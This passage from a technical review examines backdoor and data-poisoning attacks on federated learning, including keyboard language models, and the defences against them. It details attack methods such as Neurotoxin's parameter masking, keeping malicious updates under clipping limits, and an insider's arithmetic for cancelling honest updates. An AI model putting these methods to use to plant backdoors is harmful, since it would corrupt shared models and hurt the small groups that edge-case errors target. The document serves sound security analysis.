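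With eight malicious clients, or 0.01% of the total, the success rate averaged 50% over 100 rounds. On average, the server selects a malicious client only once in 100 rounds, and the chance that it selects any is 63%, so the average success rate depends heavily on when it first does. Data poisoning needed far more malicious clients to reach a similar rate, although the paper gives the number as 400 in one place and as 2.5% of clients, or about 2,000, in another.

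These results are for plain averaging. The researchers also tested clipping with added noise, and the attack still worked if at least 5% of the 1,000 clients in a single round were malicious. They call this a realistic threat. But if 0.1% of all clients are malicious, a round of 1,000 contains one on average, and the chance that it contains the 50 needed is negligible. Tighter clipping and more noise stopped even the stronger attack, but also made the model much less accurate.

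The required length of the malicious update also depended on the sentence. For "pasta from Astoria is delicious", the length was 53. Replacing "is" with the much rarer word "tastes" roughly halved it to 27, while keeping "is" and replacing "delicious" with the rarer "palatable" raised it to 90. An attacker who has to stay within a limit would therefore do better with an unusual opening and a common ending.

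### The case for norm bounding

Sun and colleagues tested model replacement on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with about 100 images from each. The server selected 30 clients per round. The attacker chose a group of writers and tried to make the model read their 7s as 1s. In earlier experiments, only the attacker had backdoor examples, but here honest clients could hold the same kinds of images with the correct labels.

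They compared an attacker who appears at fixed intervals with one whose clients the server selects at random. One attacker in every round corresponds to 3.3% of clients being malicious, and one in every tenth round to 0.33%. The two patterns gave similar results, though the fixed schedule was slightly more effective. They used the fixed schedule for their other tests because it favours the attacker and makes the results easier to interpret.

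The attack's success depended mainly on the share of malicious clients, and it weakened noticeably when that share was below 1%. It also weakened as the attacker targeted more writers, from 10 up to 50. With more targets, the model had to learn more exceptions, and honest clients had more correct examples with which to repair it.

In the norm-bounding tests, one attacker took part in every round. In most rounds, about 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2. Limiting the norm to 3 largely stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. A limit of 5 did not stop it, but adding a little random noise to the model made the attack much less successful.

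*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated these experiments and extended them to text. On handwriting, a norm limit of 5 with added noise cut the backdoor's success rate from 88% to 16%. On Reddit comments, three backdoors still succeeded 60 to 70% of the time under a limit of 10. On classifying tweets as positive or negative, clipping left a success rate of 43%, and adding noise reduced it to 35%. These defenses may therefore protect keyboard models less well than the handwriting result suggests.

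Sun and colleagues had also warned that an attacker who can take part in many rounds might find a better strategy than theirs, and other researchers soon found one.

### Backdoors on inputs that honest clients rarely have

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) proposed edge-case backdoors. These target edge-case inputs, which are natural inputs whose probability in the ordinary data is small but not zero. Inputs that could never occur would be easier for a defender to recognise.

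An attacker with a pool of candidate inputs can select the rare ones as follows.

1. They run ordinary examples through a trained model and record the values in its second-to-last layer.
2. They fit a mixture of bell-shaped probability distributions to these values, with one for each class.
3. They run the candidates through the same model and keep those to which the mixture assigns a low probability.

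The researchers used this method to confirm that their unusual handwritten 7s were rare, but they assembled the backdoor examples by hand.

| Task | Clients | Rare inputs | Answer the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 photographs | 200 | Southwest Airlines planes | "Truck" |
| Handwritten digits | 3,383 | 7s from old Swedish church records | "1" |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | People in traditional Cretan dress | An unrelated label |
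| Sentiment of tweets | 1,948 | Positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | "Negative" |
| Next-word prediction | 80,000 | Sentences about Athens | An unflattering word, as in "People in Athens are rude" |

Honest clients do not correct these errors because each one trains only on its own data. If no honest client has a photograph of a Southwest plane, the model can call such planes trucks without increasing any honest client's error. To check this explanation, Wang and colleagues gave honest clients some of the rare images with correct labels. This weakened the attack, but it was still fairly effective when honest clients held half of the rare images.

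### Keeping the update within the limit

An attacker who controls the update can keep it small enough that clipping never changes it. They train on a mixture of rare and ordinary examples and measure how far their copy of the model has moved from the current global model. Whenever the distance exceeds the clipping limit, they shrink the change back to that limit and continue training. Wang and colleagues found that doing this every ten training steps worked better than doing it every step.

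This can work because a backdoor may require only a small change to the model. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this by relating backdoors to adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered slightly to make a model err. Suppose alterations of length at most ε would make the model give the attacker's answer on k rare inputs. A change to the parameters of a single layer can then produce the same answers on the unaltered inputs, with a size of at most

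ε × √k / ρ

Here ρ measures how distinct the training examples and rare inputs are at that layer. If ε is 0.1, k is 100 and ρ is 5, a change of 0.2 is enough. The proof assumes the layer can distinguish all the examples independently, which requires at least as many units as examples. Few models trained on large datasets meet that condition, so the theorem does not guarantee that short updates will work, though it helps explain why they might.

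In the main tests of defences, an attacker joined every tenth round. The photograph and tweet tasks used ten clients per round. The table shows whether the backdoor succeeded.

| Defence | Attacker changes only the data | Attacker controls the update |
|---|---|---|
| Norm bounding | Yes, but more slowly | Yes |
| RFA, which takes a kind of median of whole updates | Yes, but more slowly | Yes |
| Multi-Krum | Not on photographs, but yes on tweets | Yes |
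| Krum | No | Yes, sometimes more easily than with no defence |

Krum can help the attacker because, if it chooses the malicious update, no honest updates dilute that update. Adding enough noise stopped a backdoor but also reduced ordinary accuracy.

Wang and colleagues also varied how often the attacker took part. With random selection, they tested shares of malicious clients from 0.5% to 5%. With a fixed schedule, they tested frequencies from an attack every round to one every hundred rounds. Rarer attacks took longer to establish the backdoor, but even infrequent ones succeeded if training continued long enough. With ten clients per round, one attack every hundred rounds gives the attacker 0.1% of the places, the ceiling that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for data poisoning. However, the tests of defences used one attack every ten rounds, so they don't show how well norm bounding works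 against the rarest attacks.

### Why a provider may not find the backdoor

Wang and colleagues prove that finding a backdoor by inspecting the finished model is computationally hard in general. Their proof assumes that the provider already has a function that gives the correct answer to every input, and only has to check whether the trained network ever disagrees with it. Any instance of 3-SAT, the standard problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, can be turned into such a check. The check is therefore NP-hard, which means that no known method can solve every case in a reasonable time.

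They also argue that searching for the backdoor by following gradients can fail. They compare a network that always outputs zero with one that outputs zero except in a tiny region. Outside that region, the second network's gradient is also zero, so it doesn't show where to search. For example, the second network might output a nonzero value only when its inputs, each between 0 and 1, average more than 3/4. A small digit image has 784 pixels, and the chance that 784 random inputs average more than 3/4 is less than one in 10⁴². The paper's proof sketch uses a threshold of 1/2, which the average of random inputs exceeds half the time, but the argument works with 3/4.

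Both results concern the worst case. They show that no efficient test can be guaranteed to find every backdoor, but a provider may still find the backdoors that real attackers are likely to use. For instance, it could check a keyboard's suggestions after the names of politicians, companies and ethnic groups. But this check would probably miss "pasta from Astoria is", and the provider doesn't have a function that gives the correct answer to every input.

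### Common and rare inputs compared

*RoFL* reconciled the two sets of findings by testing common and rare inputs under the same norm limits. On handwriting, the attacker tried to make the model read a 7 as a 1, using any 7 as the common target and a European-style 7 as the rare one. On CIFAR10, the attacker tried to make the model classify green cars as birds or Southwest planes as trucks. The server selected 30 clients per round for handwriting and 40 for CIFAR10.

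| Attacker's participation | Common inputs | Rare inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One malicious client in a single round | Attack fails | Attack fails |
| One malicious client in every round | Success rate stays below 10% | Success rate reaches 50% after 75 rounds on handwriting and 500 on photographs |

A norm limit therefore stops the quick attack on both kinds of input, but a persistent attacker can slowly teach the model a wrong answer for rare ones. The researchers conclude that these attacks exploit the model's ability to learn. A model that can learn from a few people's unusual data can also learn from an attacker's, so a limit strict enough to prevent the attacks would also hinder learning from those people.

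Common inputs were harder to backdoor, even when the attacker had several clients per round. On handwriting, the success rate was close to zero when up to 6.6% of the clients in each round were malicious, and passed 50% when 26.7% were. But the attacker can make a common input rare by adding an artificial mark to it. A small pattern of pixels raised the success rate by more than 85 percentage points on handwriting and 25 on photographs. The attacker then has to put the pattern on every input they want misread. They can do this if they upload the image themselves, but not if they want to influence what strangers see on their keyboards.

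Norm limits also reduced the advantage of model poisoning over data poisoning. On rare inputs, data poisoning achieved at least about half the success rate of model poisoning. This matters for phones, where data poisoning is the easier attack.

The limit has to be chosen carefully. The researchers set it to 1.5 times the median length of the updates in each round, so it tightened as honest updates became shorter. A minority of malicious clients cannot easily distort the median. On handwriting, a fixed limit of 10 was too loose to stop the attack on common inputs, while a limit of 0.1 slowed training unnecessarily.

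### Whether rare-input attacks work at shares of 0.01 to 0.1%

RoFL describes persistent attacks as unlikely in practice because an attacker would need to control more than 1% of all clients, or hundreds of thousands of devices in a large system, to be selected consistently. This overstates the difficulty when rounds are large. With 6,500 phones per round, an attacker who controls 0.1% of all phones would have at least one in almost every round. But each phone has much less influence than a client in a round of 30, so the number of rounds that include an attacker is a misleading measure of the threat.

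A better comparison uses the expected total push under clipping. In units of the clipping limit, this is the malicious share of places multiplied by the number of rounds. The table compares the persistent attacks in *RoFL* with two Gboard models by this measure.

| Setting | Malicious share of places | Rounds | Total push, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RoFL*, handwriting, success rate of 50% | 3.3% | 75 | 2.5 |
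| *RoFL*, photographs, success rate of 50% | 2.5% | 500 | 12.5 |
| Gboard, Portugal | 0.01% | 530 | 0.05 |
| Gboard, Portugal | 0.1% | 530 | 0.5 |
| Gboard, Brazil | 0.01% | 3,600 | 0.36 |
| Gboard, Brazil | 0.1% | 3,600 | 3.6 |

At 0.01%, the total push is at least seven times smaller than in the easier of the two successful attacks. At 0.1%, an attack on the Brazilian model would have slightly more push than the attack on handwriting. This is a reason not to dismiss rare-input data poisoning at 0.1%, especially in long training runs. The attack could still fail, because honest clients would have 3,600 rounds instead of 75 to erode the backdoor, and a keyboard model is very different from a digit classifier.

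The calculation for 0.01% also assumes that the server enforces the limit. If the server relies on phones to clip their own updates, an attacker might be able to replace the model after being selected once, even if the backdoor uses a common phrase.

More recent work has done little to settle what happens at these low shares. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences, selects clients at random because this is more practical, but makes 10% of them malicious. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reports strong results with 10 to 25% malicious clients. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) allows any minority of clients to be malicious. *ProtegoFed* (2026) found that a language model began to show a backdoor when about 2% of its training examples were poisoned, but it spread those examples across only ten clients.

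*SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) reviewed nineteen studies of backdoors that involve several malicious clients. Most of the studies reported how many clients the attacker controlled but not how many took part in training. Many of the attacks give each malicious client one piece of the trigger, which earlier papers had credited with making the backdoor stronger.

Lian and colleagues ran 875 simulations to separate the effect of splitting the trigger from that of adding attackers. Adding attackers raised the average success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points, depending on the setting, while splitting the trigger among the same attackers mattered much less. In one setting, a single attacker who took part four times came within 6.1 points of the success rate of four attackers, which supports comparing attacks by total participation. The tests mostly used image classification and plain averaging,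 so the result for phones is still missing.

Another recent attack exploits the noise that some systems add for privacy. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a system in which each client clips the gradient of every training example and adds noise before sending its update. When malicious clients followed this procedure, the noise weakened their backdoor but also hid their updates from defences that look for unusual ones. In the paper's attack, RING, malicious clients instead add false noise that cancels out when the server combines their updates. RING had an average success rate of 90.3% against six defences.

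RING is a serious problem for systems that rely on those defences, but it is less relevant to Gboard. Google's method adds noise to the sum of the updates, so individual phones add no noise for an attacker to imitate. The attack also needs at least two malicious clients to work together. If 0.01% of phones were malicious and each round used 6,500 phones, only about 14% of rounds would include two or more malicious ones. Li and colleagues made 20% of the clients in each round malicious in their initial tests of how noise affects detection.

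Researchers still disagree about whether model replacement is a realistic attack to assume. *CARVY-FL* (2026) treats it as the primary threat because the attacker can control the model without noticeably lowering its accuracy. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) considers it less realistic because it requires a stronger attacker. The earlier experiments suggest the answer depends mainly on whether the server limits the norm of updates. If it does, one malicious client in one round should achieve very little.

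### Who is harmed by errors on rare inputs

Edge-case backdoors resist correction because they rely on rare inputs, which also means that few people encounter them. Few users will type "pasta from Astoria is", so making the keyboard suggest "delicious" is of little use to an advertiser. Wang and colleagues accept that these errors would not be frequent or affect a large user base, but they worry that the errors would fall disproportionately on small groups, such as people who wear a particular ethnic dress or have unusual handwriting.

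An error could be serious for those people. A photo service that attaches an insulting label to a minority's traditional clothing would do harm even if its overall accuracy stayed the same. Similarly, people who write about Athens would be the most likely to see an insult about the city.

An attacker might also choose a phrase that is rare during training but common after release, such as the name of a little-known candidate before an election. The backdoor could then reach many more people. But honest users' phones would soon contain the phrase too, so the provider could probably correct the error by retraining on newer text.

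Some defences harm the same groups as the attack. In one simulation, Wang and colleagues gave Southwest plane images to the attacker, who mislabelled them, and to ten honest clients, who labelled them correctly. Krum never selected an update from any of these clients. Multi-Krum sometimes did, but only when several honest clients with such images appeared in the same round. In another test, Krum blocked the backdoor but also rejected an honest client with 588 correctly labelled photographs of WOW Airlines planes, so the model performed poorly on them.

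Norm bounding is less severe because it keeps every client's update. It could still disadvantage people with unusual data if their updates are longer than average, since the server would shrink those updates more. The harm from adding noise was clearer. As Wang and colleagues increased the noise, accuracy on Southwest planes fell further than accuracy on ordinary planes or on the test images as a whole.

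## How long backdoors last when participation is random

Under norm bounding, an attacker has to build a backdoor from many small contributions. Honest clients keep training the model between these contributions, and each honest round can undo part of the attacker's work. If the server rarely selects a malicious client, the backdoor grows only if each contribution lasts until the next one. The backdoor must also still work when the provider releases the model.

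### How Neurotoxin avoids being overwritten

*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) explains why backdoors decay by considering a single parameter that the attacker has raised. If honest training also uses that parameter, an honest update may lower it again, and this becomes more likely with every round. Honest training makes most of its changes to a small fraction of the parameters, so the paper's attack avoids changing those.

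1. The attacker takes the change that the previous round made to the model as a forecast of the next honest change.
2. They mark the k% of parameters that changed most.
3. They train on poisoned data, setting the gradient to zero for every marked parameter.
4. They send the resulting update.

If the last round changed a model's four parameters by 0.90, 0.02, −0.40 and 0.01, and the attacker marks the two that changed most, a malicious gradient of (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2, −0.4) becomes (0, 0.3, 0, −0.4). In the experiments, marking 1 to 5% of parameters usually worked best, while marking too many restricted the attacker too much. One backdoor lasted 44 rounds with nothing marked, 197 rounds with 5% marked, and 6 rounds with 45% marked.

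These figures are lifespans, which Zhang and colleagues define as the number of rounds after the attacker leaves until the backdoor's success rate drops below 50%. Their formula instead uses the last round above 50%, which gives a longer lifespan if the success rate drops below 50% and later rises above it again.

The main tests used next-word prediction on Reddit comments, with 10 of 8,000 clients participating in each round. The server applied norm bounding, with the tightest limit that didn't harm ordinary training. One malicious client took part in each of 40 to 100 consecutive rounds and then left.

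| Sentence the attacker targets | Ordinary attack, 40 rounds | Neurotoxin, 40 rounds | Ordinary attack, 100 rounds | Neurotoxin, 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults about a nationality | 11 | 67 | 55 | 235 |
| Insults about a skin colour | 17 | 70 | 108 | 173 |
| Complaints about a country's roads | 18 | 54 | 159 | 173 |

Neurotoxin made the backdoor last three to six times as long after a short attack, but the advantage was smaller after a long one. Adding a little random noise cut the backdoor's lifespan for the skin-colour sentence from 70 rounds to 41. Backdoors in GPT-2, a much larger language model, were harder to erase regardless of which attack planted them.

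Zhang and colleagues point out that 40 malicious updates are only about 0.2% of the 22,000 in a long training run. But during the attack, the malicious client supplies a tenth of the updates in every round. If 0.2% of the population were malicious and the server selected clients at random, a malicious client would appear about once every 50 rounds, and the backdoor would have to survive about 49 honest rounds in between. In the closest test, the attacker took part in every second round, so the backdoor had to survive only one honest round at a time, which is much easier. Even so, this shortened Neurotoxin's lifespan from 70 rounds to 51 and the ordinary attack's from 17 to 11.

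The attack also requires knowing how the global model changed in the previous round, which an attacker normally cannot learn from one Gboard phone. An attacker could pool copies of the model from several phones, or train on genuine text to estimate the change that honest participants would produce.

*BackFed* tested Neurotoxin and Chameleon, another attack designed for durability, with randomly selected attackers. Both depended on the malicious clients sharing one dataset. When their data differs, each client selects different parameters, and their updates spread into parts of the model that honest clients use. This is a modest obstacle, since an attacker who controls the phones can give them all the same data. *BackFed* also found that the original Neurotoxin code trained and tested the backdoor on the same data, so the published backdoor lifespans may be too long.

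### Newer durable attacks and the access they assume

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 report attacks that persist much longer. *SPA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains the model to process inputs with a trigger as if they were genuine examples of the attacker's target class. It also adjusts the trigger to suit the current model, as does the attack in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*. *DOPA* (2025) presents an attack from a single client. *STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) applies Neurotoxin's idea to surveillance video, so that the model labels crimes in low light as normal.

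| Attack | Malicious clients | Participation | Reported persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 1 of 100 | Random, about 10 times in 100 rounds | Above 98% success when the attack ends; about 900 more rounds in a test with three attackers |
| *DOPA* | 1 of 100 | 10 clients selected per round | Near 100% through 2,000 rounds under two defences, 1,200 rounds under trimmed mean |
| *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* | 10 to 25% in the paper's other tests | During the first 400 rounds | Over 1,000 more rounds under the FLAME defence |
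| Kaur and colleagues | 1 of 4 | All clients join every round | Below 40% success for good after about 20 rounds |

The schedule used by Zhu and colleagues is hard for the attacker, and older methods were less effective under it. On CIFAR10 with no defence, Neurotoxin reached a success rate of 64% and Chameleon 49%. But training stopped when the attack did, so these figures measure how well a backdoor builds up between selections, not how long it lasts after the attack ends.

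Some of the persistence may come from the trigger rather than the poisoning. *BackFed* found that one attack with an adjusted trigger had a success rate of up to 60% on CIFAR10 before any malicious client had sent an update. The trigger exploited a weakness the honest model already had, and nothing in honest training specifically removes it. Zhu and colleagues themselves call such a weakness a "natural backdoor". Like other artificial triggers, the adjusted trigger would be of little use on a keyboard.

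The surveillance attack is less durable than the paper's abstract suggests. Kaur and colleagues report that when the attacker poisoned only some rounds, the success rate was above 25% for an average of 336 rounds after the attack, but these rounds were not consecutive. It exceeded 50% in only two or three rounds, and on average it fell below 25% for good after 120. Even a clean model would miss some crimes in dark footage, so part of the 25% may be ordinary error. The attacker was also one of only four organisations and held 38% of the training videos.

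### An attacker selected about 15 times in 1,000 rounds

*Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Neves, 2025) comes closest to testing rare, random selection. Its attack, MIGO, begins after ordinary training has largely converged. The malicious client trains on a mix of correct and poisoned examples and keeps its update at about the same magnitude as an honest one, so the backdoor enters the model gradually.

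In the hardest test, one of 1,000 clients (0.1%) was malicious, and the server selected 10 clients per round. The attacker took part about 15 times over 1,000 rounds. The backdoor's success rate rose a little each time and fell slightly in between. For three backdoors on CIFAR10, it ended between 79% and 97%, so the contributions accumulated even though they were about 65 rounds apart. The attacker was somewhat lucky, because the expected number of selections was 10 and the chance of 15 or more is about 8%.

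Neves also measured what remained of the backdoor after the attackers stopped. In the tests below, 1% of clients were malicious for 300 rounds and took part in about 30 of them.

| Task and backdoor | Highest success rate | 100 rounds later | 300 rounds later | 600 rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, Southwest planes as trucks | 99% | 99% | 97% | 91% |
| CIFAR10, dogs as trucks | 93% | 91% | 81% | 33% |
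| Handwriting, old Swedish 7s as 1s | 83% | 45% | 27% | 24% |
| Reddit, an insult about Athens | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The backdoor on rare planes lasted longer than the one on dogs, as expected of an edge-case backdoor. But the Reddit backdoor also used a rare input, and it vanished within 100 rounds. Even with a malicious client in all 300 rounds, its success rate was 39% after 100 honest rounds and zero after 300. The Reddit task is the most similar to a keyboard's, so backdoor lifetimes on photographs are a poor guide to how long a backdoor would last in Gboard.

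### A 2026 remeasurement with random selection

In March 2026, *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* compared six existing backdoor attacks under the same conditions. They were model replacement, edge-case backdoors, Neurotoxin, two attacks in which several clients cooperate (DBA and CerP) and A3FL, which adjusts its trigger during training. The paper tested all six on images (CIFAR10 and FEMNIST), but only four on text (IMDB film reviews and AGNews articles) and tables (Purchase100 shopping records and Texas100 hospital records).

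Each simulation had 100 clients, between 1% and 10% of them malicious, and the server selected 10 clients at random each round. In the "practical" setting, clients held different mixes of data, some trained for less time, and some updates failed to arrive. The "ideal" setting removed these differences.

The researchers object to judging an attack by its success in the final round, which may be unusually good or bad. They average it over the last 10% of rounds instead. If training lasts T rounds and s is the success rate in a round, then

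sustained success = (sum of s over the last 0.1 × T rounds) / (0.1 × T)

They also report how much s varies over those rounds, and the average and variation of the model's ordinary accuracy. Suppose a backdoor's success rate alternates between 90% and 10%. A final-round measurement could give either number, while the new measures give an average of 50% and a spread of 40 points.

This measure captures whether a backdoor survives between the attacker's contributions, but not its lifespan, because malicious clients remain eligible throughout. With one malicious client among 100, the attacker takes part about once every ten rounds, or roughly five times in the last 50 rounds of a text or table task.

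In the ideal setting, several attacks succeeded almost completely on many datasets. The practical results were much less uniform:

- On Texas100, the edge-case attack worked consistently, while DBA, model replacement and Neurotoxin had low success at every malicious share.
- On Purchase100, DBA did well at one share, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point, which a provider would notice. Model replacement was largely ineffective.
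- On CIFAR10, IMDB and AGNews, several attacks kept high success rates, although those on CIFAR10 could vary a lot from round to round.

Attacks with more malicious clients were not always more successful, and success on one dataset was a poor predictor of success on another. The researchers conclude that earlier evaluations "substantially overestimate poisoning risk", and they attribute the weaker results to both random selection and differences between clients. But the two settings, as the researchers define them, differ only in the clients' data, devices and connections, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of random selection. Model replacement may also have done badly because the researchers ruled out scaling up malicious updates, which is how that attack normally works.

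The simulated population of 100 is far too small to represent cross-device learning on phones, and the malicious shares of 1 to 10% are 10 to 100 times the ceiling for data poisoning and 100 to 1,000 times the ceiling for model poisoning. The server used plain averaging with no defence, which also favours the attacker, so an attack that failed here would probably do no better against a protected system. The researchers also implemented untargeted attacks but left out the results because they were incomplete.

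### Whether durability makes up for rare selection

At realistic shares, the average gap between rounds that include a malicious client depends heavily on the size of the round.

| Clients per round | 0.01% malicious | 0.1% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 rounds | 20 rounds |
| 100 | 100 rounds | 11 rounds |
| 6,500 | 2 rounds | 1 round |

With 50 clients per round and 0.01% of clients malicious, the gap between rounds that include a malicious client is longer than any backdoor lifespan that Zhang and colleagues measured on Reddit data after 40 rounds of attack. With 0.1% malicious, the gap is slightly longer than the lifespan of an ordinary backdoor but much shorter than that of a Neurotoxin backdoor. With Gboard's 6,500 phones per round, the gap almost disappears, but each malicious update makes up only 1/6,500 of the average, compared with a tenth in most of the durability tests.

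The total push under clipping (M × T × limit) takes account of both effects. It assumes that contributions never fade. If each one keeps its full strength for L rounds and then vanishes, the amount present in the model at any time is only about

M × L × limit

By the same measure, the 40-round Neurotoxin attacks had a total push of 4 times the limit, since each of the 40 updates made up a tenth of a round. A Neurotoxin test with 100 clients per round needed 150 malicious updates, or 1.5 times the limit. The attackers in *SPA* and MIGO faced no fixed limit, but their 10 and 15 updates were equivalent to 1 and 1.5 full updates. A successful backdoor therefore seems to need a total push of at least about 1, although the figure surely varies with the task and the trigger.

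At a malicious share of 0.01%, reaching 1 would require contributions that last 10,000 rounds. The published Gboard models trained for 530 to 3,600 rounds, so even a permanent contribution would fall short. At 0.1%, contributions would have to last 1,000 rounds. Some image backdoors have lasted that long, but the longest lifespan on Reddit data that Zhang and colleagues report for their smaller language model is 302 rounds, after 80 consecutive rounds of attack.

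The 0.1% ceiling is for data poisoning, in which the attacker cannot choose which parameters to leave unchanged. Neurotoxin, *SPA* and MIGO all require control of the training code or the update, so their ceiling is 0.01%. In a large phone network whose server enforces a clipping limit, durable attacks do not make up for how rarely the attacker is selected. They could matter for a small app that lets in fake clients, where a malicious share of several percent would get the attacker selected nearly as often as in these experiments.

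Without an enforced limit on update size, one boosted update can install the whole backdoor, which then has to survive only until the provider releases the model. A more durable backdoor can be installed earlier, so the attacker has more rounds in which to be selected. Suppose 0.01% of clients are malicious and the server selects 50 per round. The chance that a malicious client takes part late enough for the backdoor to survive until release is 8% if the backdoor lasts 17 rounds and 30% if it lasts 70. With 6,500 clients per round, a malicious client would almost certainly take part in the last 17 rounds, so the attacker would hardly need the extra durability. In *BackFed*, a one-round model replacement succeeded 99% of the time on CIFAR10 under plain averaging and never under norm bounding.

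## Malicious insiders in cross-silo consortia

Federated learning on phones gets much of its protection from the large number of participants, which a consortium lacks. One malicious organisation among ten of equal size has a tenth of the weight in every average, and its backdoor does not have to last through long gaps between contributions. But the members of a consortium know each other's identities and usually sign contracts. They also hold large datasets, so a few false records make little difference.

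### One insider among ten hospitals

Suppose ten equally weighted hospitals train a model with one parameter, whose best value is 10. In each round, an honest hospital sends an update equal to half the remaining distance to 10. An insider at the tenth hospital wants the parameter to stay at 4.

Under plain averaging, the insider can wait until the model reaches 10. The nine honest hospitals then send 0 and the insider sends −60, so the average of the ten updates is −6 and the model drops to 4. In the next round, the honest hospitals each send +3, for a total of +27. The insider cancels this by sending −27, and the model stays at 4. The insider can estimate the honest updates from their own hospital's data and correct any mistake one round later.

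Now suppose the server clips every update to a length of 1. The insider can send only −1 per round, so the model slips from 10 to 9.9 and the honest hospitals start to pull it back. The decline stops at about 9.78, where the nine honest updates add up to 1. If m of n organisations are malicious and honest ones send a fraction s of the remaining distance, then

lasting error = (m × limit) / ((n − m) × s)

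| Malicious organisations | Lasting error with a limit of 1 and s = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 of 50 | 0.04 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.22 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.50 |
| 1 of 4 | 0.67 |

Real hospitals have different data and real models have millions of parameters, so these numbers only illustrate the pattern. Norm bounding prevents the insider from taking over the model, but the insider can still hold it slightly away from its best value.

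Backdoors are a greater concern. With one malicious member in ten, the attacker's total push under norm bounding (malicious share of members × number of rounds × norm limit) equals the limit after 10 rounds and ten times the limit after 100. The successful backdoors in earlier experiments needed a total push of roughly 1 to 12.5 times the limit. Norm bounding therefore gives a consortium much less protection than it gives a large phone network against a patient insider who targets rare inputs.

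### The argument that organisations will not attack

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning impractical in cross-silo federated learning. An outsider would have to break into a bank or hospital with professionally maintained software and remain there throughout training. They contrast this with ordinary data breaches, in which thieves steal information without changing the victim's systems. For members to carry out an attack, several would have to collude in breaking their contracts, or one would have to hack and risk prosecution.

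This argument is weaker under plain averaging, where one malicious organisation can poison the model alone. An intruder also doesn't have to stay long, because a single boosted update in the last round can replace the model.

The researchers had ruled out model poisoning, so they simulated only data poisoning. Fifty organisations each collected records from many users, such as bank customers or patients, and trained on everything they received. Each compromised user supplied 100 times as much data as the average user, with false labels. The researchers either spread these users evenly or concentrated them in a few organisations. The effect on accuracy was negligible in both cases, even under plain averaging.

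This is good evidence that a few dishonest customers or patients can do little harm, but much weaker evidence about insiders. When the researchers illustrate the concentrated case, 50 compromised users make up an entire organisation, but that organisation supplies only 2% of the average. One hospital in a group of ten would supply 10%, five times as much.

The researchers explain the evenly spread case by saying that the many honest users in each organisation dilute the poison, but this also depends on the organisation's size. If an organisation has 50 users, as in the illustration, a single user with 100 times the normal amount of data supplies two-thirds of its records. Dilution works only if organisations are much larger or remove oversized submissions, which the researchers expect real ones to do. They did not test backdoors, or poisoned records with correct labels, which would be harder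 for staff to spot.

### Employees, suppliers and rival members

An employee with access to a hospital's training computer could attack the shared model without breaking in or recruiting accomplices. The consortium's contract binds the hospital, but the employee still risks dismissal and prosecution. They could replace the hospital's model update, or simply change labels in its database and leave the software alone. Changing labels is data poisoning, but it can affect all of an organisation's records instead of a few users' records.

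The incentive is probably clearest in banking. A criminal gang could pay a bank employee to label its payments as legitimate, so that a shared fraud model learns to ignore them at every member bank. This would be a backdoor on a rare pattern, the kind of attack that norm bounding handles worst.

*PPFPL* (2025), which presents a defence against data poisoning in consortia, excludes attacks by employees of the organisations that combine and verify the updates. It allows for malicious members but assumes they are a minority, on the grounds that large organisations have reputations to protect. Concern for reputation deters a company from cheating more than it deters an employee who acts alone.

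A compromised supplier could do more damage than any single member. In the European project MELLODDY, ten drug companies trained shared models to predict the effects of molecules. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) explains that one technology company, Owkin, managed the central training account, and that all ten drug companies prepared their data with the same software package. If an attacker had slipped malicious code into shared software like this, it could have run at every company and made every update malicious, in which case a robust aggregator could not have helped.

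A member might also want its rivals to have a worse model. Oldenhof and colleagues argue that an attacker that also needs a good model has "no real incentive" to do this. They cite earlier work in which manipulating training data could reduce the malicious party's accuracy more than the other parties'.

However, a member can sometimes poison the shared model and keep a clean copy. In the ten-hospital example, suppose the insider sends −60 in the final round, after the model has reached 10. Everyone receives a model with a value of 4. The insider knows their update lowered it by 6, so they can add 6 back to recover the model at 10. This works only at the end of training, because honest members would otherwise compute their next updates from the damaged model.

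MELLODDY's design limited what such an attack could achieve. The companies shared the first part of the model, but each trained its own final part privately, so no company could directly set another's predictions. For each prediction task, a company could also choose whichever model did best on its own data, including models it had trained alone. If the shared model had been obviously damaged, a company would therefore have lost only the benefit of collaborating, typically a 4% improvement in classifying molecules, plus its share of the expense. The third year's computing alone cost about $1.2 million.

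### Audits and threat models in real projects

MELLODDY was careful about security but concentrated on protecting trade secrets. Its risk analysis assumed that members would follow the training procedure while trying to learn about each other's compounds. Dieckmann and Göller mention model poisoning as a possible attack in *IT security of the MELLODDY platform*. They report that an outside company reviewed the code and tried to break into the platform before each yearly run. Engineers then fixed the problems, and the company tested again. Training could start only if at least six of the ten drug companies voted in favour.

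After the audit, at least three drug companies had to review any code change for security problems. These controls would make it difficult for a supplier to insert malicious code unnoticed. They would offer less protection against an employee who enters false measurements, because each company prepared its own data on its own premises. The shared software checked whether the values were plausible, which might catch absurd numbers but not believable false ones.

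MELLODDY's server also couldn't clip updates or discard unusual ones, because the project used secure aggregation. Without it, an attacker with one company's update could have determined, with over 90% accuracy, whether a compound was in that company's training data. An extra layer of encryption hid even the combined update from the server. Oldenhof and colleagues note that secure aggregation also made it harder to measure how much each company had contributed.

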